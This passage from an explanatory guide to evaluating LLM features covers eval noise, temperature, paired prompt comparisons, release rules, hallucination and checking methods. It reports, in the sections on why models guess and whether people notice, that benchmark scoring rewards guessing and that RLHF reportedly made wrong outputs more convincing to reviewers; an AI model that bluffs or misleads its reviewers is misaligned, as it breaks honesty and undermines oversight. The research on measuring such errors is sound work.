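With 100 cases, the error could not fall below 2.9 points even with unlimited trials, because the 1/12 would remain. The first few extra trials help most. Going from one trial to two removes a third of the variance and going to four removes half, but no number of trials can remove more than two thirds. A few trials of each case may still be worth running, since a trial takes one model call, while somebody has to decide the right order for each new case.

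The answer changes if the restaurant cares only about a fixed list, such as its ten most common orders. Differences in difficulty between sentences then add no uncertainty, because the result doesn't have to generalise to other sentences, and only the variation between repeated trials remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes this exception but thinks it rarely applies, since most evals are meant to measure an ability beyond their own questions. Wang therefore criticises the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, which reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, so a single-run score near 50% has a standard error of at least 5 points when the choice of tasks is included.

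### Setting the temperature to zero

Developers often hear that they should set the temperature to zero to make an eval less noisy. Miller's formula shows the effect. If a test has one-token true-or-false answers, and success rates at temperature 1 are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single trial of each case gives a variance per case of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Extra trials lower it towards 1/12.

At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so cases with a success rate above one half always succeed and the rest always fail. Half the cases now score 1 and half score 0, which gives the success rates a variance of 1/4. Repeating trials doesn't reduce this variance, because every trial of a case gives the same result. With 100 cases, the standard error therefore stays at 5 points instead of falling towards 2.9.

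Miller reaches the same figures under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" and adds an example in which the score itself changes. If success rates are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average at temperature 1 is 67%. Three quarters of the cases have a success rate above one half. At temperature zero those cases always pass and the rest always fail, so the average becomes 75%. A restaurant that tested at temperature zero but ran its product at temperature 1 would publish a score 8 points higher than the success rate its customers get.

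Real success rates are not spread so evenly, and a feature that almost always succeeds or almost always fails on a given case would change little at temperature zero. Still, Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, show the predicted tradeoff. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions, which extra trials on the same questions cannot reduce.

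Setting the temperature to zero does not make repeated runs of an agent give the same results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run selected. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

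### Test cases that resemble one another

All these formulas assume independent test cases, and developers often break that assumption by rewording existing cases to enlarge a suite quickly. Ten sentences with ten rewordings each make 100 test cases, but a model that understands one version of the avocado sentence will probably understand most of the others, and if it misunderstands the sentence, many cases fail together.

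Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school maths problem from a template. A small maths model answered sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score from one set to the next was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The usual 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the target score only 51% of the time.

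A standard formula from survey research approximates the damage. With *m* cases in each group, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. Groups of ten therefore multiply the variance by about 7.7, and the 100 problems carry as much information as 13 independent ones. That raises the standard error by a factor of 2.8, somewhat less than the 3.5 that Qiu measured. The simple formula ignores the fact that sets of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, which made their scores unusually steady.

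Cases within a group are sometimes less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project form a group, the typical correlation was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The correlation depends on both the cases and the model, so a developer has to estimate it from earlier results.

A dozen rewordings of the avocado sentence are still a good way to find wordings that fail. But if they were as correlated as the maths templates, they would count as only about 1.3 independent cases in the pass rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, handles this by asking most questions in six paraphrases and treating the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. Evaluators can also compute clustered standard errors, which use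 the observed correlation within groups. Miller found that these were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage of text. With few groups, even this correction is not enough. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole templates, the intervals for the ten-template design still covered the target only 85% of the time, so it is better to collect sentences from more sources.

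### Comparing two prompts

A developer usually wants to know whether a new prompt is better than the old one. Running both on the same test cases makes this much easier to answer. Suppose the restaurant tries an old and a new prompt on the same 200 independent cases, once each, with these invented results:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 160 | 4 |
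| **Old prompt fails** | 14 | 22 |

The old prompt passes 164 cases (82%) and the new one 174 (87%), an improvement of 5 points. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 200 cases, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.87 × 0.13/200), or 3.6 points. The 95% interval would run from −2 to +12 points, so the new prompt might be worse.

Here, however, the two prompts agree on 182 cases, which provide no evidence about which prompt is better. Scoring each case as +1, 0 or −1 for the new prompt gives a variance of 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error is √(0.0875/200), or 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about +1 to +9 points. A sign test, which uses only the 18 disagreements, gives a similar answer. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would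 occur about 3% of the time.

Wang measured what pairing and repeated trials achieve together, using millions of individual predictions and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for two models that each solve about half:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
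| Unpaired, one trial | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many trials | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

As the last row shows, repeated trials help more in a comparison than in a single score. The same questions tend to be hard for two similar models, so pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty. The randomness of individual trials remains, but extra trials can average it away. Wang found that after pairing, this randomness typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the difference from a doubtful 1.7 standard errors to a very clear 3.5. Two versions of one prompt on the same model should be at least as similar as those runs, so the restaurant can expect a comparable benefit.

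Wang's data come only from evals that score correctness, and the analysis does not correct for grouped questions. Wang warns that with enough trials, even a tiny but consistent difference becomes statistically significant, so the developer still has to decide whether a gain of half a point is worth having.

The same quantities tell a developer how many cases to collect. Miller gives the number needed to detect a difference δ as

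*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* / δ²

where *V* is the variance of the paired difference on one case. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the bell curve and depend on the acceptable error rates. For a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With the restaurant's variance of 0.0875, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 275 cases, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,700.

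In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, but the calculation uses the wrong paired variance. Two scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired variance of 1/12, not 1/9, so the correct number is about 730. Many agent benchmarks are smaller than either number.

Detecting smaller differences also takes more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500-task benchmark would take about 9 runs. Halving the gain to 1 point would quadruple that to about 36 runs.

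### Errors that extra test cases do not remove

A standard error calculated from test cases and trials does not account for choices that the evaluator made once and kept, such as the wording of a prompt or the model that grades the answers. Kaplan cites a finding that this omission makes standard errors in typical language-model evaluation pipelines 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

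The figure comes from Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where it has a narrower meaning. Messing compared a simple standard error with a fuller one in a few demonstrations, not in a sample of published evaluations. Messing adds that the gap is larger for more subjective and complex tasks.

Such a large gap can come from the choice of judge. In the safety demonstration, three language models judged whether 141 answers were safe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the final score, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Someone who used a single judge and calculated the standard error from the 141 answers would miss the largest source of error.

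Adding data can make this omission worse. In a second demonstration, Messing used judges to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With 100 matches, simple 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 79% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed each interval around one judge's scores.

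The gap was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge because it has an answer key. The simple intervals there covered the true accuracy 91 to 93% of the time. The restaurant's case is closer to MMLU as long as code can compare each order with the correct one. Its prompt is also part of the product, so the wording is the same in the eval and in customers' use. The restaurant would be wrong to double its error bars because of the 40 to 60% figure, though it would have more reason to worry if a language model graded its confirmation messages.

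### A release rule for the ordering feature

Suppose the current version of the ordering feature gets 95% of orders right. The owner would not accept a fall to 90%, which would double the number of wrong orders. The developer collects 300 independent sentences, runs the new version once on each, and releases it if at least 279 orders (93%) are correct.

This rule can go wrong in two ways. If the new version is as good as the old one, it will fail 15 cases on average, but by chance it will fail 22 or more about 4.9% of the time. That is the false-alarm rate. If the true success rate has dropped to 90%, the new version will fail 30 cases on average, but it will fail 21 or fewer about 4.6% of the time, and the restaurant will release it. The binomial distribution gives both figures, along with those for smaller and larger suites:

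| Test cases | Failures allowed | False alarm (true rate 95%) | Missed drop (true rate 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 12.8% | 20.6% |
| 300 | 21 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 600 | 42 | about 1% | about 1% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With 300 cases, allowing 24 failures would cut false alarms to 0.9% but pass 14% of versions with a true rate of 90%. No threshold makes the rule sensitive to small declines. Under the original limit of 21 failures, a version with a true rate of 92% would still pass about 30% of the time.

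A new project can start with far fewer cases. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 drawn from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. If a prompt edit raises the success rate from 50% to 85%, the improvement will be clear in 50 cases, but a fall from 95% to 90% could easily go unnoticed.

For long agent tasks, 300 runs may be too expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for each check. Sequential testing reduces the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the restaurant's version, the developer takes the cases in random order and keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each failure doubles the ratio, because failures are twice as likely at a true rate of 90% as at 95%. Each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95,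 a reduction of about 5%. The developer blocks the release if the ratio reaches 19 and goes ahead with it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

These limits keep both error rates at about 5%. Five failures in a row would block the release, and 55 successes in a row would approve it. On average the test would need about 160 cases for a version as good as the old one and 130 for one that had dropped to 90%, roughly half the fixed number. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%. If the cases run out before the ratio reaches either limit, the developer can return "inconclusive", the third verdict in Bhardwaj's framework, and collect more cases.

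The rule also treats the old version's 95% as known, although that figure is an estimate. Running both versions on the same 300 sentences avoids this problem and allows a paired comparison. If the grader makes mistakes, the threshold also needs adjusting, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to do this using the grader's measured error rates.

An overall pass rate also counts every failure equally, but serving nuts to someone with a nut allergy is worse than leaving out a portion of avocado. The restaurant can keep allergy requests in a separate suite and require 300 successes out of 300. By the rule of three, a version that mishandled 1% of these requests would pass only about 5% of the time. This requirement causes more false alarms, since a version that failed only once in a thousand requests would be blocked about a quarter of the time.

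## Fluent errors: outputs that read well and are wrong

A pass rate is useful only if the grader can recognise a wrong output. This is often easy with ordinary code. If somebody deletes the vegan bowl from the price list, `order_total` stops with an error message that names the missing item. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, two bowls at 950 cents come to 952 cents, and anyone who knows the menu can see that the total is too low. Some bugs in ordinary code are harder to notice, but many cause crashes or absurd values.

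Suppose the restaurant's feature also answers questions about the menu. A customer asks whether the miso dressing contains gluten. It does, because the restaurant buys miso made with barley, but the model replies, "No, our miso dressing is gluten-free, so you can enjoy it on any bowl." Nothing crashes, and the reply has the grammar, length and friendly tone of a correct one.

A fluent error is an output that is well formed and plausible but wrong. Fluent errors include invented facts, which many researchers call hallucinations, and misreadings, such as an order in valid JSON that puts avocado on both bowls when the customer asked for it on only one.

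### Why the errors are fluent

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection were true. The model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur in almost every document, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The model has also learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it writes one even if it never read that person's birthday.

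To make the argument precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any base model can do this job if somebody labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The test mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts. The model's rate of written errors then obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

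where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term *δ* measures miscalibration: it compares how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and in real text. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore write many wrong ones.

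For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate can be expected to be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

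The restaurant's dressing is an extreme case because its recipe probably appears nowhere in the training text. Unless the developer puts the recipe in the prompt, the model can only give the sort of answer restaurants usually give.

Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable, but their positions are compatible because they define hallucination differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know," so they reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say it to everything else and never hallucinate. For the restaurant, "I'll check with the kitchen" is a good answer.

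### Why models guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate, and they compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, if that chance is 30%, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores zero.

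Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits doubt on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 30% of them right:

| | Admits doubt | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 28 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | 72 |
| Score with 3 points off per wrong answer | 60 | −12 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that produces 28 falsehoods ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit.

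Human preferences can also encourage fluent errors. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. The reward model learns that preference, so it can score a plausible invention higher than an admission of ignorance.

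Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as in the table above.

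The restaurant can use the same rule in its eval. If it accepts a wrong answer about gluten only when the model is at least 99% sure, it should deduct 99 points for each wrong answer and nothing for "I'll check with the kitchen." The rule assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models do this reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are easier to assess than a free-form reply to a customer.

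### Wrong answers on an economics exam

Akimitsu came across the ignored temperature settings while measuring how an irrelevant passage affects a model's answer and whether the damage is visible in the response.

Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem contained a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the way to reach it. The median problem was 226 words long, and the red herring added about 37. Akimitsu posed both versions with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." This gave 240 prompts, and 38 models answered each one five times. Of the 45,600 planned responses, 45,402 received a score. The rest were cut off or failed with an error.

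The models answered 58.7% of the original problems correctly. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average and reduced it in 37 of the 38 models. The worst-affected model lost 27.3 points. On the prompts that asked for an explanation, the grader also assessed the reasoning:

| | Original problem | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
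| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Stability over five runs (1 = never changed) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The answers and the reasoning got much worse, but the last three rows of the table hardly changed. On the original problems, 85.9% of answers followed from the reasoning but only 62.2% were correct, so at least 23.7% of responses gave a wrong answer that followed from their reasoning. With the red herring, at least 35.5% did.

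Models that reason by default were more accurate overall but not clearly better at resisting the red herring. They lost 11.4 points to it, against 13.9 for models without a reasoning mode, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The average stability score doesn't show that reasoning models changed their answers slightly more often when the red herring was present, while models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent as they became less accurate. Token use and cost didn't rise, so a developer who monitored spending would have seen nothing unusual.

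In separate requests, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average, although they got more of them wrong. This difference could be chance (*p* = 0.071), so it only weakly supports the "more confident" in the title of Akimitsu's paper. A stronger result is that the red herring lowered accuracy most on problems the models considered easy, by 17.6 points in the quarter a model had rated easiest and 6.1 points in the quarter it had rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the red herring, so their accuracy on those problems could not fall.

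A calm tone, a complete derivation and the same answer on every run are poor evidence that an answer is right. A developer needs to check the response against something outside it, such as a verified answer.

Akimitsu ran the experiment alone, in one field, and shares the problems only on request. Another language model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the answers. A second model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample of 2,750, but two models can make the same mistakes. The accuracy result doesn't depend on the model grader, however, because the drop was larger, at 21 points, among the 7,434 answers that a fixed rule could grade. The marks for reasoning and coherence have no such check. Akimitsu also cites earlier studies in which one irrelevant sentence or clause sharply lowered accuracy on school arithmetic, so the effect isn't limited to economics.

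The restaurant's developer can copy the design by adding irrelevant remarks to existing test cases. For example, a customer might write, "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado. My sister had the tofu last week and loved it." The remark about the tofu doesn't change the correct order, so the developer doesn't need to work out a new answer.

### Whether people notice

A human reviewer seems the obvious safeguard, but reviewers often accept fluent errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training with a reward model described above. For the question-answering task, 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program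 and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned a bonus. These are the shares of wrong outputs that the reviewers accepted:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made wrong outputs more convincing. That conclusion is now doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Fluri and colleagues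 supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tried this in one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

Their criticism is about what the training did to the model, but reviewers accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before RLHF. The time limit probably explains much of this, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read carefully in three minutes. But someone who checks a few hundred customer replies in an afternoon will be similarly rushed.

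More recent experiments have looked at what people do when a fluent answer is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

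In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average reported confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked for advice a little less often and did better, but the share of correct answers was still only 17% with AI, compared with 33% without it.

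The design measures deference more than the ability to spot errors, because a participant who doesn't remember the uniform can't recognise a wrong colour. Following advice is also sensible when the adviser is usually right. However, another experiment, on "cognitive surrender", suggests that people follow wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that its 359 participants followed a chatbot's correct answers 92.7% of the time and its incorrect ones 79.8% of the time.

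*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and recorded how people used them for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those of the 77 participants who relied on the model most tended to skip reading the task and copy whole paragraphs. They also accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it.

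Expertise helps reviewers catch fluent errors, at least when they know what happened. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who missed it was the least experienced. A single error is weak evidence, but a trial with beginners is consistent with this. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students AI explanations of cases. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and their confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right.

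The audit of discharge notes also found six omissions. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

At the restaurant, a reviewer who reads only the reply about miso dressing will probably approve it. The reviewer should have the recipe at hand and preferably decide on the right answer before reading the model's.

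### Checking an answer claim by claim

One way to avoid judging a reply by its overall impression is to split it into claims and check each against a source. Suppose a customer asks about nuts, and the feature replies: "The vegan bowl contains no nuts. It comes with rice, tofu and avocado, and our kitchen is completely nut-free." The check has four steps:

1. Split the reply into statements that can each be true or false on their own.
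2. Find the part of the source that bears on each statement. Here the source is the restaurant's recipe sheet.
3. Mark each statement as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Calculate the share of supported claims, and record whether the whole reply is supported.

| Claim | Recipe sheet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The vegan bowl contains no nuts | Lists every ingredient, none of them nuts | Supported |
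| It comes with rice and tofu | Lists both | Supported |
| It comes with avocado | Lists avocado as a paid extra | Contradicted |
| The kitchen is nut-free | Has no information about the kitchen | Not mentioned |

Half the claims have support, and the false or unfounded ones are now easy to see. The last claim is the most dangerous, because a customer with an allergy might rely on it.

The two measures in the fourth step can differ widely. If a reply makes ten claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

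Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, used this method on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. It entered factual questions with known answers from the SimpleQA benchmark into Google and saved each summary with the passages it cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess whether the summary answered the question correctly, and its own model to assess whether the cited passages supported each claim.

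According to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald, the analysis covered 4,326 searches. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Oumi found support for only 67% of the individual claims in the later round, and only 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. The newer model was more accurate, but its citations were less useful for checking its answers. Readers may take the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

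Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people usually search for. Oumi also had to assume that Google's model had used only the passages it cited, and it checked its own grader by hand on just 25 accurate summaries. The error rate of about 9% therefore applies to difficult factual questions in early 2026, and the rate for ordinary searches may well differ.

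Results for news questions also vary. The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, found a significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Staff from 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a BBC/EBU toolkit. The toolkit counts an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user. In a later, narrower test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). A developer can't assume that any of these products' error rates applies to their own and has to measure it.

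Claim-by-claim checking has limits. An unsupported claim may still be true, as when the restaurant's kitchen is nut-free but the recipe sheet doesn't mention it. The check can also pass a false claim if the source is out of date, for instance because the cook has switched to a dressing with peanuts. It misses omissions too. If a reply leaves out the sesame but lists the other ingredients correctly, every claim in it passes. To catch omissions, the developer also has to list the facts a good reply must contain and look for each one. A language model usually splits the reply into claims and judges them, so the biases of LLM judges affect the result.

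### Comparing several answers

When no source is available, a developer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that has no firm basis for an answer will often invent a different one each time. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Send the same prompt, say, ten times in separate conversations, with a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "22 grams of protein" and "The bowl has 22 g" form one group.
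3. Measure how evenly the answers spread over the groups.
4. If the spread exceeds a chosen limit, withhold the answer or pass the question to a person.

A common measure of spread is entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Semantic entropy is entropy calculated over groups of replies with the same meaning, rather than over their exact wordings. Suppose five of ten replies give the vegan bowl 22 grams of protein, three give 18 and two give 30. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.5 bits. If all ten replies agree, it is zero.

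Kalai and colleagues give an example in which this works. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Only one date can be right, so the differing answers are a clear warning that the model may be wrong.

The method fails in another of their examples. They asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Every reply was 2 or 3, and the correct answer is 1. With only two distinct answers, the entropy could not have exceeded 1 bit, and a developer who took the majority answer would have been wrong. The likely cause is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. That handicap is the same in every run. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spelled the word out letter by letter, got the right answer.

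Disagreement measures how much a model's answers vary, not how far they are from the truth. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability *q* in each run, all ten runs agree on it with probability *q*¹⁰. For *q* = 0.4, that probability is about one in 10,000, so the runs will almost certainly disagree and reveal a problem. For *q* = 0.95, it is about 60%. The errors a model makes most reliably, which affect the most customers, are the ones this method is most likely to miss. At temperature zero, it would miss nearly all of them.

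Akimitsu's results suggest that such stable errors are common. With the red herring present, the models got about half the explained answers wrong but changed their answers only about 0.65 times on average over five runs. A bug in the restaurant's code can also cause a stable error, for instance by putting last month's recipe in the prompt for all ten runs.

The method also raises false alarms. Ten different replies to "What goes well with the vegan bowl?" may all be good suggestions, so the method suits only questions with one right answer. A model might also wrongly group "contains no nuts" with "may contain traces of nuts", although the difference matters to someone with an allergy. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, which may be acceptable in an eval but expensive if repeated for every customer's question.

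The restaurant should check answers about gluten against the recipe sheet. Ten replies that all call the miso dressing gluten-free have an entropy of zero, but they are all wrong if the recipe lists barley.

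## Correct format, wrong content, and the reverse

A reply about miso dressing only has to be true and helpful, but an order also has to be in a form that the restaurant's system can read. Code can check the form easily. An output has schema validity if it parses and has the required fields and types. Intent success, which means that the output does what the customer asked, is a separate property, so the avocado sentence can lead to four kinds of output:

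| | Intent met | Intent missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Format right** | `{"items": [{"item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 1, "extras": ["avocado"]}, {"item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 1, "extras": []}]}` | `{"items": [{"item": "vegan_bowl", "quantity": 2, "extras": ["avocado"]}]}` |
| **Format wrong** | `One vegan bowl with avocado and one without` | `Two vegan bowls with avocado` |

The code that reads the JSON rejects the plain sentences. The customer has to wait, but the software can call the model again, and the failure appears in the logs. The valid order for two bowls with avocado is a fluent error. It goes straight to the kitchen, and a developer who measures only schema validity would count it as a success.

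### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding keeps a model's output in the required format by ruling out every token that would break it. The developer usually describes the format in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying fields, types and permitted values. For one entry in the restaurant's order, the schema might be:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "required": ["item", "quantity", "extras"],
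 "properties": {
   "item": {"enum": ["vegan_bowl", "miso_soup"]},
   "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
   "extras": {"type": "array", "items": {"enum": ["avocado", "tofu"]}}}}
```

The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that separates valid texts from invalid ones.
2. At each step, it uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next.
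3. The model computes a probability for every token as usual. The software sets the probability of each disallowed token to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the rest until they add up to 1.
4. It samples from the remaining tokens, adds the chosen one to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

If *p*(*s*) is the model's probability for an allowed token *s*, and *Z* is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability of *s* is *p*(*s*)/*Z*.

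Suppose the model has just written `"quantity":` for the first bowl. It gives 50% to `1`, 20% to `2`, and 30% to a quotation mark, which would begin the word "one". The schema requires an integer, so the software masks the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities add up to *Z* = 0.7, and dividing by *Z* gives 71% for `1` and 29% for `2`. The right and wrong tokens are both more likely than before, but the odds between them are still 5 to 2.

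*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to a whole output. Masking divides the probability of each valid output by the product of the *Z* values along the way. That product is never greater than 1, so a correct order cannot become less likely if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The same is true of valid but wrong orders. A schema describes orders in general, so it cannot require the number of avocados to match what this customer typed.

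The result of Nguyen and colleagues also holds only if the schema permits the right answer. If the restaurant's schema allowed only one entry per order, with one list of extras, no valid output could put avocado on just one of two bowls. The schema above permits only bowls and soup, so if a customer asked for pizza, the model would have to order one of those unless the developer had added a way to decline.

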